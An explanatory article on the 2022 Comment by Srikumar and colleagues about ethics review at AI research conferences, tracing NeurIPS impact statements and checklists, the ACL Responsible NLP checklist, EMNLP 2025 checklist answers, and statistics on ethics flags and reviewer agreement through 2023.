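# Srikumar et al. (2022) on ethics review at AI research conferences

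## The 2022 Comment and its three recommendations

*Advancing ethics review practices in AI research* (2022), by Srikumar, Finlay and colleagues, is a four-page Comment, or opinion article, in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on what conferences and journals should do about the harm that AI research can cause after publication. By December 2022 a handful of conferences had begun to ask authors about the social effects of their work, and some had recruited reviewers to read papers only for ethical problems. Srikumar and colleagues thought this a good start, but argued that it would succeed in the long run only if organisers studied what such reviews achieve, tried more kinds of them in more fields, and set up places to compare results.

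The Comment has eleven authors. Madhulika Srikumar, Rebecca Finlay and Hudson Hongo worked at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, universities, civil society groups and news media. Rosie Campbell was at OpenAI, Joelle Pineau at Meta AI and McGill University, Grace Abuhamad at the software company ServiceNow, and Carolyn Ashurst at the Alan Turing Institute. The other four came from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (a British government body), the Future of Privacy Forum, Lancaster University and Harvard's Belfer Center. The group wrote mainly for conference organisers and journal editors, and assumed that researchers themselves must help foresee the consequences of their work.

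### Why conferences, and why review boards are not enough

AI conferences run peer review and archive the accepted papers, as journals do in most other sciences. Their organisers therefore largely decide which work the field publishes and notices. *A Culture of Ethical AI* (2022), a workshop report from the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, gives this influence as the main reason to start with conferences. It argues that researchers under pressure to publish quickly get little reward for thinking about ethics, and that a conference can change that.

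Universities already have ethics committees, called institutional review boards (IRBs) in the United States. IRBs protect the people who take part in a study, but much AI research has no such participants. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022) points out that many guidelines exempt work on public or repurposed datasets, which makes up much of the field. When a board does review a project, it considers what might happen to the participants, but normally not what might happen to the people on whom the finished system is later used. After a business meeting at NAACL 2021, a conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), several researchers said that the association's own ethics review was unnecessary because American IRBs covered the same issues. *Just What do You Think You're Doing, Dave?* (2021), which proposes a checklist on the use of language data,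 responds that the system discourages IRBs from considering the long-term effects of research at all.

Srikumar and colleagues add that IRBs overlook the welfare of data workers, such as people paid to label training examples. Participants in the CIFAR workshop said that some boards treat paid online labelling as separate from human-subjects research and approve it faster, which gives researchers a reason to prefer it.

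The two systems also differ in timing. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, compared IRBs and research funders with the rule that NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, introduced in 2020. IRBs consider a narrow set of effects, but they do so early, while the design can still change. Funders also act early and ask about effects on society, though mostly about benefits. NeurIPS asked about broad effects, good and bad, but only after the research was complete.

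A conference that fills this gap takes on questions its field may not have settled. Prunkl and colleagues give the example of a 2015 paper on internet censorship. The researchers used the browsers of thousands of people around the world, without telling them, to test which websites were reachable. The programme committee of SIGCOMM, a computer networking conference, debated the paper at length, then published it with a statement at the top that flagged the ethical problem.

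### Statements, checklists and codes

Srikumar and colleagues sort existing ethics reviews by what authors have to do:

- **Impact statement.** NeurIPS 2020 required every paper to include a passage on its possible good and bad effects on society.
- **Checklist.** NeurIPS 2021 gave authors a form that prompted them to think about negative effects while writing, along with other matters.
- **Code of ethics.** ICLR, another large machine learning conference, had authors read and acknowledge a code when they submitted. It expected them to discuss ethics in the paper only where necessary.

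Srikumar et al. call this a sliding scale and note that most conferences and journals were not yet on it. The scale covers what authors submit, but little of how a submission is then reviewed. In all three examples, reviewers could flag a paper for ethical problems, but the consequences varied widely between venues. NAACL 2021 is listed under impact statements because it offered authors an optional section on ethical considerations. According to its ethics chairs, it also had a 38-member ethics committee from 22 countries that could recommend rejecting a paper. Comparing one conference's statement with another's checklist requires knowing about these differences.

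### The recommendations

Srikumar and colleagues call for more research on ethics review. They say organisers should first state what a review is for, because otherwise nobody can tell whether it works. They suggest that the aim might be for individual authors to reflect on the likely effects of their work, and for the field to build a sense of shared responsibility and, in time, to identify and reduce harm. Conferences should then survey authors and reviewers, analyse the answers with information scientists, and publish the findings.

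Which papers should get an ethics review depends heavily on the purpose of the review. Emily Bender and Karën Fort, who chaired the ethics committee at NAACL 2021, report that their goals were primarily educational. The committee therefore reviewed every paper that reviewers had flagged with good reason, even those heading for rejection on technical grounds, so that these authors got advice too. According to Prunkl and colleagues, NeurIPS 2020 sent its ethics advisers only the flagged papers with strong technical reviews. This saves work and is sensible if the aim is to keep harmful papers out of the proceedings, but it is a poor way to teach authors about ethics.

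As a preliminary measure of change, Srikumar and colleagues propose checking whether researchers become more explicit about the downsides of their work. This is easy to count, but researchers can satisfy it by writing more frankly about risks without changing the research. The Comment itself gives a reason to be suspicious of the measure, since most of the NeurIPS authors in one survey it cites had spent less than two hours on their statements, perhaps when the project was nearly over.

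Srikumar and colleagues argue for more experiments by pointing out that NeurIPS had adopted ethics review even though it deals largely with methods and theory, while the leading computer vision conferences, whose papers are closer to practical applications, had nothing comparable at the time. They want trials across the subfields of AI, especially where researchers have applications such as hiring, policing or health care in mind. They accept that organisers would be working without established best practices, and suggest that it may be easier to start with a voluntary scheme, because authors and reviewers could get used to the process and nobody would have a reason to game it.

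A voluntary scheme may not produce the knowledge that Srikumar and colleagues want, because the people who volunteer for an ethics exercise are probably those who already care about ethics. The CIFAR workshop distinguished researchers who are keen, researchers who are willing but feel ill-equipped, and researchers who do not think any of this is their job. Organisers would learn very little about the last group from a voluntary scheme. Prunkl and colleagues had instead encouraged conferences to make impact statements part of peer review, reasoning that an author facing a deadline will work on the paper first, particularly if the statement hardly affects acceptance. But they also expected compulsion to worsen some bad effects, including resentment. An experiment could inform the choice between voluntary and compulsory schemes if someone ran both versions.

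The last recommendation is to create venues where conference organisers and journal editors regularly exchange experience. Srikumar and colleagues would also invite funders, publishers, social scientists, lawyers, public interest advocates and policymakers. They mention modest first steps, such as an annual workshop at a major conference, but their models are more ambitious. Scientists met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In the 1990s, funders of genome research met in Bermuda and worked out how laboratories should share their data. Srikumar and colleagues argue that these meetings set norms that shaped each technology for years.

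The comparison makes the proposal look somewhat stronger than it is. Funders can make data sharing a condition of a grant, but a conference can only reject a paper, and the researchers can then submit it to another. A forum of organisers would have to agree on common rules, or at least share information, to have similar influence.

### What the argument rests on

The Comment reports no new data. It relies on four studies for its evidence of how authors behave: a survey, an analysis of preprints and two analyses of impact statements. Srikumar and colleagues say all four concern NeurIPS 2020, a single conference in the first year of a new rule. Abuhamad was the lead author of the survey and Ashurst of the largest analysis of statements, so two of the people calling for more research had done much of what existed. The Comment also draws on the ACL conferences, which had been trying out their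 own ethics committees, as examples in its sorting of practices and through the report by Bender and Fort. This thin evidence is enough to support a call for more, but it could not show that any form of ethics review reduces harm, and the Comment does not claim that it does.

Much of the programme comes from Prunkl and colleagues, who had already complained that NeurIPS had not explained the precise purpose of its statements. They had asked organisers to collect data, publish their evaluations and hold public discussions of whether the rule was worth keeping, and had proposed clearer guidance, outside experts and prizes for good statements. Srikumar and colleagues say they are building on this work, and they extend it from one conference to many.

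Srikumar and colleagues are less worried than Prunkl and colleagues were about the harm impact statements could do. Prunkl and colleagues discussed these harms at length. They warned that asking computer scientists to forecast social consequences in a paragraph might trivialise a hard subject, and that readers might take false comfort from a list of risks that leaves out the serious ones. They thought a conference should keep the requirement only if the benefits outweighed such harms. The Comment reduces much of this to a remark about box-ticking. Ashurst co-wrote both articles, and the journal names Carina Prunkl as one of the Comment's referees, so the Comment is more a continuation of the earlier article than an independent second opinion.

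### The workshop of February 2022

The third recommendation had a small trial before the Comment came out. On 16 February 2022, CIFAR, the Partnership on AI and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, held a three-hour workshop for conference organisers and specialists in AI ethics. The workshop's report lists 29 participants, including Abuhamad, Finlay and Pineau. Srikumar helped organise the workshop.

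Inioluwa Deborah Raji of the Mozilla Foundation, who had co-chaired the ethics review at NeurIPS 2021, spoke about the hostility to the first impact statements. According to CIFAR, Raji said many researchers held an "over-the-wall" view of their work, in which they toss a finding over a wall to engineers, who build something, toss it over another wall to users, and are responsible for how it is used. Raji objected that companies now produce or co-author a growing share of AI papers, so the researcher and the engineer may work in the same building or be the same person. Raji also pointed out that some problems arise in the research itself, such as a harmful study design or a conflict of interest. Raji wanted conferences to align their rules because differing rules make it harder to hold anyone accountable.

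The participants disagreed about checklists. Margarita Boyarskaya of New York University argued that checklists apply the same questions to very different technologies, hide the norms of whoever wrote them, and limit the harms that researchers will think to look for. Others feared that organisers would regard a completed checklist as sufficient and drop the open-ended statements. Supporters argued that many researchers do not know where to begin and that a prompt gets them started. The participants settled on using both checklists and open-ended statements, which is the first of the five proposals in the CIFAR report. The others were to train authors and reviewers through exercises instead of lectures; to bring in people whom AI systems affect, including data workers, and pay them for their time; to give awards for papers that are strong both technically and ethically; and to slow the publishing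 cycle with rolling deadlines and the option to revise and resubmit.

The report offers all this as options for organisers, and none of it was binding. Since authors often take a rejected paper to another conference, participants also suggested that they might have to submit the earlier reviews with it, which would have required coordination between conferences.

### Whether a lasting forum followed

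Language technology already had such a committee. The ACL founded its Ethics Committee on 6 October 2021, four months before the workshop, to keep guidelines consistent across ACL conferences. The committee began by merging the guidelines of three 2021 conferences into common advice for authors, reviewers and organisers. According to ACL's *2022Q1 Reports* (2022), it decided that it would only advise, leaving the reviewing to each conference. It also chose not to give authors a checklist, for much the same reasons as Boyarskaya. The committee still meets every month, according to ACL's *2026Q1 Reports* (2026).

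It has also begun to compare results. ACL's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences* is a public table in which ethics chairs record how many papers they handled and the outcomes, for conferences from 2020 to 2026. The rows for several conferences, including ACL 2022 and ACL 2023, give the chairs' names but no figures. The committee is made up of language technology specialists and doesn't include the funders, advocates and policymakers whom Srikumar and colleagues had in mind.

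No similar body appears to link NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the computer vision conferences. NeurIPS still recruits its own ethics reviewers, most recently through a call for volunteers (2026). Cranor, Hazelwood and colleagues (2024) wrote guidance for organisers across computing, *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research*, on behalf of the Computing Research Association. They found that ethics requirements were still much more common in some subfields than in others, and asked conferences to publish the number and broad outcomes of their ethics reviews. The guidance was a single document and was not backed by a standing group of organisers.

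Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, illustrate the problems that a lack of coordination can cause. They traced 446 papers that received an ethics flag from an ICLR reviewer, were rejected or withdrawn, and later reappeared in public. In 370 of them, the authors had either ignored the concern or changed little besides the wording. Some of those concerns may have been mistaken, since usually only one reviewer had raised them, and the method misses any project that its authors abandoned because of a flag. Still, new reviewers may never learn of the earlier flag. Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors disclose it in confidence when they resubmit, a narrower version of an idea raised at the workshop four years earlier.

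Computer security has the same difficulty. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, examined 99 calls for papers from the four leading security conferences and interviewed 20 researchers. The conferences had not aligned their policies or explained their purpose, and interviewees complained that the rules changed from year to year. When USENIX Security required an ethics section for 2025, it rejected over 20 per cent of submissions in the first cycle, mainly because the section was missing. Hantke and colleagues propose a steering body for ethics across the conferences and have opened a public wiki as a first step.

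Organisers of the big AI conferences sometimes meet. In a call for papers, Wang (2026) announced a panel on the use of AI in writing and reviewing papers, with past, present and future chairs from NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and two imaging conferences. It is due at a NeurIPS workshop on 12 and 13 December 2026.

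## What authors wrote: NeurIPS impact statements and EMNLP checklists

NeurIPS required impact statements in 2020 and gave authors brief instructions for writing them. In the call for papers, the organisers asked authors to describe the "potential broader impact" of their work, including its ethical aspects. The statement did not count towards the page limit. Authors who could foresee no consequences could say so, and the organisers supplied a sentence they could use.

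Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, note that the organisers were unclear about what could get a paper rejected. A page of frequently asked questions ruled out rejecting a paper solely because of its statement, while the call for papers warned that the conference might reject a submission on ethical grounds. The two rules are compatible, since the first concerns the statement and the second the research, but authors had to work that out for themselves. Other guidance was limited to links to a 2018 proposal for such statements, two unofficial guides and one earlier paper that ended with a similar section. About 9 per cent of submissions lacked the statement, though accepted papers had to include one in their final version.

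### How authors approached the task

Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, shared an anonymous online survey through mailing lists, Slack channels and social media. Fifty people replied, 37 of whom had submitted a paper. The vast majority of these had spent less than two hours on the statement, and 31 had written it without help from anyone but their co-authors. More than three-quarters believed that the conference had ignored the statements, and almost 90 per cent found it unclear how reviewers would assess them. Even so, 16 of the 37 were confident that theirs was adequate.

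Some respondents were scornful, with one writing, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others felt unqualified to judge the social effects of their research, and a few said the exercise had usefully made them think. Ninety-two per cent said examples of impact statements would have helped.

The two-hour figure, which the Comment repeats, comes from the very few people who chose to answer, in a year when NeurIPS received over 9,000 submissions. Those people may have had unusually strong feelings about the rule. Still, the figure is consistent with the statements, most of which were short.

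### What the statements said

Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020), in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, read preprints of 35 accepted papers before the final versions came out. They described recurring habits and quoted examples, but did not count how often each occurred. Some authors treated a technical advance as a benefit to society in itself. Others took "harm" to mean war, disaster or trouble for the company deploying the system, and overlooked harm to individuals. Several left responsibility to the engineers who would later use the method. Some authors did better, admitting that they could not foresee the effects of theoretical work, and one paper named the crowd workers who annotate data as people the work might hurt.

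Boyarskaya and colleagues blame "failures of imagination", a phrase from the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, and call for frameworks that help researchers think about who might be affected and how. The survey suggests instead that authors had little reason to spend time on the statement. Both explanations may be true, but frameworks only help authors who are willing to make an effort.

Nanayakkara and colleagues read impact statements from accepted papers in random order and stopped at 300, when new statements no longer added themes. Efficiency, such as shorter training times, was the most common impact they counted, appearing in 30 per cent of the statements. Bias followed at 24 per cent, robustness and reliability at 21 and privacy at 19. The environment appeared in 10 per cent and effects on work in 6. Many authors treated efficiency as good in itself and did not say who would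 gain from it, so much of the broader impact they described was on their own field. The figure for bias is hard to interpret because some authors meant discrimination, some meant a statistical property, and some did not make clear which.

Not all theorists used the official exemption from discussing consequences. In 27 statements from the same sample, they wrote that theoretical work had no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences, while in 30 they described their work as theoretical but still discussed possible consequences.

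In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the proceedings. These were the accepted papers, roughly a fifth of submissions, though Srikumar and colleagues describe them as submitted papers. The difference matters a little because the data exclude rejected papers and because some authors who had at first skipped the section must have added it after acceptance.

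The average statement was 169 words long and the median 138. The shortest was "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3, which had co-authors whose main job was to analyse its ethical implications. This is some evidence that statements are longer when someone has time to write them.

Ashurst and colleagues counted 185 papers, or 10 per cent, as opting out. They assumed that any statement over 60 words was a real attempt and sorted the 361 shorter ones by hand. Of these, 74 were ambiguous, and they counted 45 of those as opt-outs. The share could be from 7 to 11 per cent, depending on how the ambiguous statements are classified. The share varied much more by subject, with 25 per cent of theory papers opting out, against 2 per cent of papers on applications. Within applications, statements in computer vision averaged 166 words, against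 223 in language processing even without the GPT-3 paper.

Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms to see whether authors emphasised benefits over harms. Words related to "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, and words related to "negative" 3.6 times. This is a crude proxy, as they acknowledge, because a sentence about curing a disease may contain no synonym of "positive". Nanayakkara and colleagues provide better evidence from a close reading, which found some statements that mentioned only benefits and others that ended a list of benefits with one brief caveat about misuse.

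### From a required statement to an optional one

The chairs of NeurIPS 2021 reviewed the rule and concluded that authors wanted both more guidance and more flexibility. They replaced the compulsory section with a compulsory checklist covering reproducibility, research ethics and effects on society. One question was whether authors had discussed any potential negative societal impacts. The conference encouraged such a discussion but would not reject a paper for omitting it. Authors could put the discussion anywhere in the paper. It now counted towards the page limit, but authors got an extra page for this and other new requirements.

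The change allows a rough test of the Comment's suggestion that conferences start with voluntary schemes. In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (2022), Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues searched the 2021 papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a statement in 768 of them, or 32.9 per cent. A year earlier, about 90 per cent of accepted papers had contained at least an attempt at one. The search may have missed discussions that used other words. Liu and colleagues read 12 of the 1,566 papers without a match and found no discussion, but if one in ten of those 1,566 papers had contained one, a sample of 12 would still have included none of them more than a quarter of the time. Even if the search had missed that many, the share would be below 40 per cent.

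There is little sign that the remaining third, who chose to write statements, wrote better ones. The median statement in the body of a paper was 113 words long, somewhat shorter than in 2020. Liu and colleagues coded a random sample of 231 statements. Although the conference had asked for negative impacts, 36 per cent of the sample discussed positive ones, and some discussed only those. The guidelines also asked how authors might reduce the harms they identified. Only 26 statements proposed a way, and five described something the authors had already done, such as designing an algorithm that needs less computation and therefore less energy.

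More often, authors treated the problem as outside their control. They wrote that malicious users might abuse the method, that practitioners should take care when applying it, or that the whole subfield had the same issues. Another 18 statements said that theoretical work has no societal impact. Authors probably wrote these because the checklist still included the question for every author, so the statements were less voluntary than the rule suggests.

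The comparison is a flawed experiment because NeurIPS also changed the statement's page limit, guidance and focus when it made the statement optional. The change was also from compulsory to voluntary, not the reverse. Still, a drop from nine papers in ten to one in three is large, especially in a community that already had a year's practice. A conference that follows the Comment's advice should expect statements from a minority of its authors.

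### The Responsible NLP checklist

Language technology conferences went further with checklists. ACL Rolling Review (ARR), the shared review system for the ACL conferences, has its own Responsible NLP Research checklist (NLP is natural language processing). The programme chairs of NAACL 2022 developed it with ARR's editors, largely from the NeurIPS 2021 checklist and two earlier ones on data use and reproducibility. The ACL's ethics committee, which had decided not to issue its own checklist, advised them.

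The current version has 23 questions, and authors answer each with yes, no or not applicable. Five are parent questions, which head the sections of the form, and the other 18 are child questions beneath them:

- **A, for every paper:** limitations and potential risks (two child questions).
- **B, scientific artefacts such as code, data and models:** citation, licences, intended use, privacy, documentation and statistics (six).
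- **C, computational experiments:** computing resources, set-up, reporting of results and software settings (four).
- **D, human annotators or participants:** instructions, pay, consent, ethics approval and demographics (five).
- **E, AI assistants:** how the authors used them (one).

An author who answers no to a parent question, for example because the study involved no annotators, should answer no or not applicable to its child questions and need not explain. An author who answers yes must answer each child question separately. Authors must cite a section of the paper when they answer yes, and give a reason or the missing information when they answer no. ARR says that answering no is not grounds for rejection, but that it will reject without review any submission that systematically omits these references and reasons.

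The form requires an explanation from authors who admit they did not discuss risks, but not from those who answer "not applicable". This makes the less candid answer easier for an author who has not thought about risks.

Some authors may also doubt that answering no is harmless. Jinnath and Zhao (2026) report in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* that an earlier study, *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023), examined 10,405 anonymous submissions that used an older reproducibility checklist. Papers with more yes answers had higher acceptance rates. Careful researchers probably document more and also write better papers, so the answers need not have influenced any reviewer, but an author who hears of the correlation may well tick yes. Some authors in that study gave the same answer to every question.

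For years only reviewers and organisers saw the checklist answers. ACL Rolling Review (ARR) then announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) that EMNLP, one of the main ACL conferences, would publish the checklist of every accepted paper, and that later ACL conferences would do the same. ARR wanted transparency and hoped authors would think harder if they knew colleagues could read their answers.

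### Reading the EMNLP answers

Jinnath and Zhao collected these checklists for 3,214 papers, 1,809 from the main conference and 1,405 from Findings, a second track for work with a narrower contribution or less exhaustive evaluation. The checklists contained 73,922 answers. They extracted the answers with software that included a language model, then compared 71 checklists with the originals by hand and found three errors in 2,911 items. The data are reliable, but they don't fully support some of the conclusions.

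They claim that 53 per cent of authors dismissed the potential risks or social impacts of their work. The checklist question was "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?" In the main track, Jinnath and Zhao count only 223 cases (12 per cent of the papers) in which authors answered no and owed an explanation, so the 53 per cent apparently includes the much larger number who answered "not applicable". Some of these authors were surely avoiding the question. Others may have been justified, since ARR expects many papers to be foundational research without a particular application, and its guidance encourages authors to discuss risks if they see a path to an application.

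The same difficulty affects the comparison between ethics and reproducibility. Jinnath and Zhao report that authors answered yes far less often to the questions about human annotators than to those about artefacts and experiments, and call this lower compliance. But the questions about annotators do not apply to papers that used none, and a fairer figure would leave those papers out.

About 47 per cent of main-track authors said they had discussed risks. The share who actually did may be lower, because some of them cited a limitations section that covered only technical shortcomings. Jinnath and Zhao did not systematically check the contents of the cited sections.

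Jinnath and Zhao also looked at 2,074 main-track cases in which authors had answered no to a child question and had to give a reason. They classify 44.9 per cent of the reasons as poor, meaning that the author left the space empty or wrote at most ten words. Only 213, about a tenth of the total, were empty. The other poor reasons were short, but a short reason can be a good one. One of the two model explanations in their appendix states that the artefacts "are used with their original license". The full sentence has eight words, so they would class it as poor. They acknowledge that word counts are a basic measure, but still describe these answers in the abstract as "poor or bad-faith".

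The missing explanations are harder to excuse. On the risk question, 17.1 per cent of those who answered no gave no reason, the highest rate for any question. There were about 38 of them, or 2 per cent of the main track. They had said only that they did not discuss risks, but Jinnath and Zhao present them as claiming that their work carries none.

Contradictions are better evidence of carelessness because they do not depend on anyone's view of what a good answer looks like. Some authors, for example, said that they had neither used nor created any artefacts, and then that they had documented them. The share of checklists with such contradictions is 6 per cent in the abstract, but in the body of the paper it is 15.5 per cent (281 papers) for the main track and 18.1 per cent for Findings. Jinnath and Zhao do not explain the difference, but the higher figures come with a breakdown by section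 and are probably right. If so, about one author team in six did not check a form that would appear under their names.

It is unclear whether publishing the checklist answers made authors more careful. Jinnath and Zhao have no earlier year for comparison. They believe that authors knew their answers would become public, but ARR announced this on 11 June 2025 to people planning to "commit" papers to EMNLP, that is, to send papers already in the system to that conference. Some authors may have filled in the checklist before they heard about the change.

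Jinnath and Zhao recommend that the form disable child questions once the parent answer is no, which would end the contradictions with almost no effort. They also want a minimum word count, which would make answers longer but not necessarily more substantive. Their request that reviewers look harder at the risk question is more promising, because someone would then have to read the answer.

### What authors must supply in 2026

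NeurIPS has kept the arrangement it adopted in 2021. Its current handbook requires the checklist but not a section on broader impacts (NeurIPS, 2026). NeurIPS still expects authors to consider negative effects, which they may discuss anywhere within the page limit. It instructs reviewers to reward authors who are frank about limitations and possible harm, and answering no on the checklist is typically not grounds for rejection.

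ICML, another large machine learning conference, still has a policy on impact statements and refers authors to it in its 2026 instructions. In 2025, ICML told authors who used datasets containing copyrighted material to address this in their impact statements.

The ethics statement is still optional at ICLR, which took submissions for its 2027 conference in September 2026. The statement can be up to a page long and does not count toward the page limit. But ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires a section on the use of AI.

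The Comment complained about the field of computer vision. By 2023 the computer vision conference CVPR had ethics guidelines adapted from those of NeurIPS 2021, and in 2026 it asks reviewers to look favourably on discussions of societal impact. Its new requirement is a form on computing resources. CVPR shows the answers only to a separate committee, not to reviewers, so authors have no reason to write what they think a reviewer wants to read.

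## What ethics reviewers did at NeurIPS and the ACL conferences

Some conferences also recruited ethics reviewers so that they did not have to rely only on what authors wrote about their own work. At NeurIPS, a technical reviewer can flag a paper by ticking a box on the review form. For example, a reviewer might do this if a face recognition system was trained on photographs from the web and the reviewer doubts that the people in them gave consent. The conference then sends the paper to ethics reviewers, who comment on the problem and suggest remedies, and the authors can reply. The technical reviewers and the area chair, a senior researcher who oversees a group of papers, weigh this exchange along with the science.

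Under the 2026 NeurIPS handbook, ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper. The programme chairs, who run the selection, can reject one on ethical grounds in extreme cases, however good the science is. Under the same handbook, technical reviewers should report an obvious violation, such as a paper on making autonomous weapons more lethal, directly to the area chair instead of requesting an ethics review. The conference may therefore reject some papers on ethical grounds without any ethics reviewer seeing them, and statistics on ethics reviews will not include these rejections.

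### The 2020 pilot

NeurIPS first tried ethics review in 2020, with 22 ethics reviewers. They read a paper only if it had an ethics flag, the area chair shared the concern and the technical reviews were strong. Thirteen papers qualified. The organisers, quoted in the Computational Complexity blog post *The Ethics Board* (2021), said they rejected four papers "because of ethical considerations" and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes, such as discussing risks more fully or removing a problematic dataset. The other two presumably needed no changes. The post notes that outsiders could not tell which criteria led to the rejections.

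NeurIPS appears to have been able to reject a paper on ethical grounds alone in 2020, although Liu and colleagues write that this became possible only in 2021. NeurIPS warned in its *Call For Papers* (2020) that it could reject papers on ethical grounds "regardless of scientific quality or contribution", and all four papers rejected on those grounds had strong technical reviews. It also told technical reviewers in its *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020) to keep ethical concerns out of their scores. The confusion may come from the separate promise by NeurIPS (2020) not to reject papers over their impact statements alone.

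VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020) reports that the conference's communications chair, Michael Littman, said the final acceptance of a flagged paper depended on a positive assessment from the ethics reviewers. That would have given them an even stronger power, a veto, but the technical reviewers, area chairs and programme chairs all took part in the four decisions.

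### A larger and milder process in 2021

Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021), in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, describe the 2021 reviews as "educational, not prohibitive". For that reason they sent every flagged paper to ethics reviewers, including papers heading for rejection. Technical reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, or 2.9 per cent. The conference had recruited 105 ethics reviewers and assigned two to each flagged paper.

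The ethics reviewers found a wide range of problems. Some papers generated realistic faces or voices without discussing misinformation, and others used datasets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons. Some researchers had attacked publicly deployed systems without properly warning the operators before publication. The reviewers often asked only for more discussion in the paper, but in other cases they wanted further experiments, a different dataset or limits on the release of code.

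NeurIPS conditionally accepted eight papers, and all eight eventually met the conditions. It rejected one paper on ethical grounds because the chairs thought the authors could not realistically make the required changes before the deadline for final versions. The separate datasets and benchmarks track, which joined the process late, rejected another paper partly for ethical reasons.

In 2021 NeurIPS rejected one of 265 flagged papers on ethical grounds. Most of the 265 would have failed on technical grounds, and 42 (about 16 per cent) got in. Among flagged papers that were otherwise good enough, NeurIPS therefore rejected roughly one in 43, against four in 13 the year before. Part of the difference must come from the area chairs, who had filtered out weaker concerns in 2020. Even so, an author with a strong paper had much less to fear from an ethics flag in 2021.

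It is harder to tell whether the reviews educated anyone. Bengio and colleagues report that some authors made significant improvements, but do not say how many did. Authors replied to 140 of the 452 ethics reviews, a low rate for a process meant to start a conversation, though the reviews arrived late and authors whose papers were likely to be rejected had little reason to reply.

### How often reviewers agreed

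The 2021 conference also provides a test of how consistent the flags were, because two independent committees reviewed the same 882 papers as part of a wider experiment. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, with three in common. If both had chosen at random, the expected overlap would have been 23 × 22 / 882, or about 0.6 papers. An overlap of three or more would happen by chance only about one time in fifty, so the flags probably reflected something in the papers. But only one committee flagged 39 of the 42 flagged papers, so whether a paper got an ethics review depended mostly on who read it.

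Ethics reviewers agreed more often. Bengio and colleagues say that for 61 per cent of the papers with two ethics reviews, at least one reviewer ticked a box for "no ethical issue". In 42 per cent of those cases the other reviewer disagreed. This means that:

- the two reviewers split on about 26 per cent of the papers (0.61 × 0.42);
- neither saw an issue in about 35 per cent (0.61 × 0.58);
- both saw one in the remaining 39 per cent.

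The ethics reviewers agreed on about 74 per cent of the papers, when two people guessing at the same rates would have agreed on half. If one ethics reviewer saw an issue, the other did too about 75 per cent of the time, whereas if one committee flagged a paper, the other flagged it only about 13 per cent of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the technical reviewers, who had to pick out a few papers from hundreds, while the ethics reviewers knew that somebody had already raised a concern. Still, finding the right papers seems to have been a bigger problem than judging them.

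The answers to another question are less reliable. For 82 per cent of the papers, at least one ethics reviewer said that the authors had not acknowledged the issue. But neither reviewer had seen an issue in 35 per cent of the papers, so at least 17 per cent must fall into both groups. In those cases a reviewer faulted the authors for not acknowledging an issue that neither reviewer had seen, probably because the form was confusing.

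### False alarms and missed papers

In 2021, some technical reviewers flagged papers for badly presented results, and others flagged plagiarism, which the form wrongly listed as an ethical issue for this process. Late in the process, Bengio and colleagues searched for withdrawn datasets, surveillance and the generation of faces or voices, and found papers that nobody had flagged. They recommended that future chairs run such a search systematically and automatically add the papers it finds to ethics review.

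Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, report the same two problems a year later. Technical reviewers flagged 419 papers in the main track, but chose no category of concern for 115 of them. The ethics chairs checked these 115 by hand and found no apparent issue in 103. The other 304 flagged papers may include more false alarms. A keyword search again found papers with clear problems that the technical reviewers had missed.

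In the datasets and benchmarks track, reviewers flagged 81 papers, and 31 had confirmed issues. The ethics chairs considered 25 of these serious and thought another four severe enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance. The track's own chairs made the final decisions, which Luccioni and colleagues do not report. They say people were still asking whether a sound paper could be rejected for ethical problems alone, although the 2020 call for papers had already answered that question.

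For 2023, NeurIPS (2023) reports 395 flags among 12,345 main-track papers and 107 among 976 papers on datasets and benchmarks. The conference had 396 ethics reviewers, about three times as many as the year before. The rate of flags fell from 2022 by either of the counts published for that year, and the chairs took this as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. That is doubtful, partly because the review form had changed. Main-track reviewers now had to name an area of concern, which probably discouraged careless flags. Another reason for doubt is that the chairs count 362 main-track flags and 112 datasets flags for 2022, where Luccioni and colleagues had counted 419 and 81, and do not explain the change. The chairs also say that the number of flags on datasets papers fell, which is true only by their own count.

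The chairs appear to have calculated each area's 2023 percentage from the 2022 total, so the counts are more reliable. A paper can appear in several rows.

| Area of concern (main track) | 2021 | 2022, later count | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, bias and fairness | 34 | 47 | 122 |
| Privacy and security | 51 | 63 | 91 |
| Data and algorithm evaluation | 22 | 35 | 83 |
| Potential applications and impact | 52 | 47 | 76 |
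| Research integrity | 47 | 56 | 63 |
| Responsible research practice | 30 | 30 | 61 |
| Legal compliance | 28 | 17 | 39 |
| Breach of the Code of Ethics | – | – | 53 |
| All flagged papers | 265 | 362 | 395 |

Flags for discrimination more than doubled in 2023, partly because the new form required reviewers to be specific. In 2022, 80 flagged papers had no area specified, and reviewers had marked another 38 with "I don't know". The new form removed both options.

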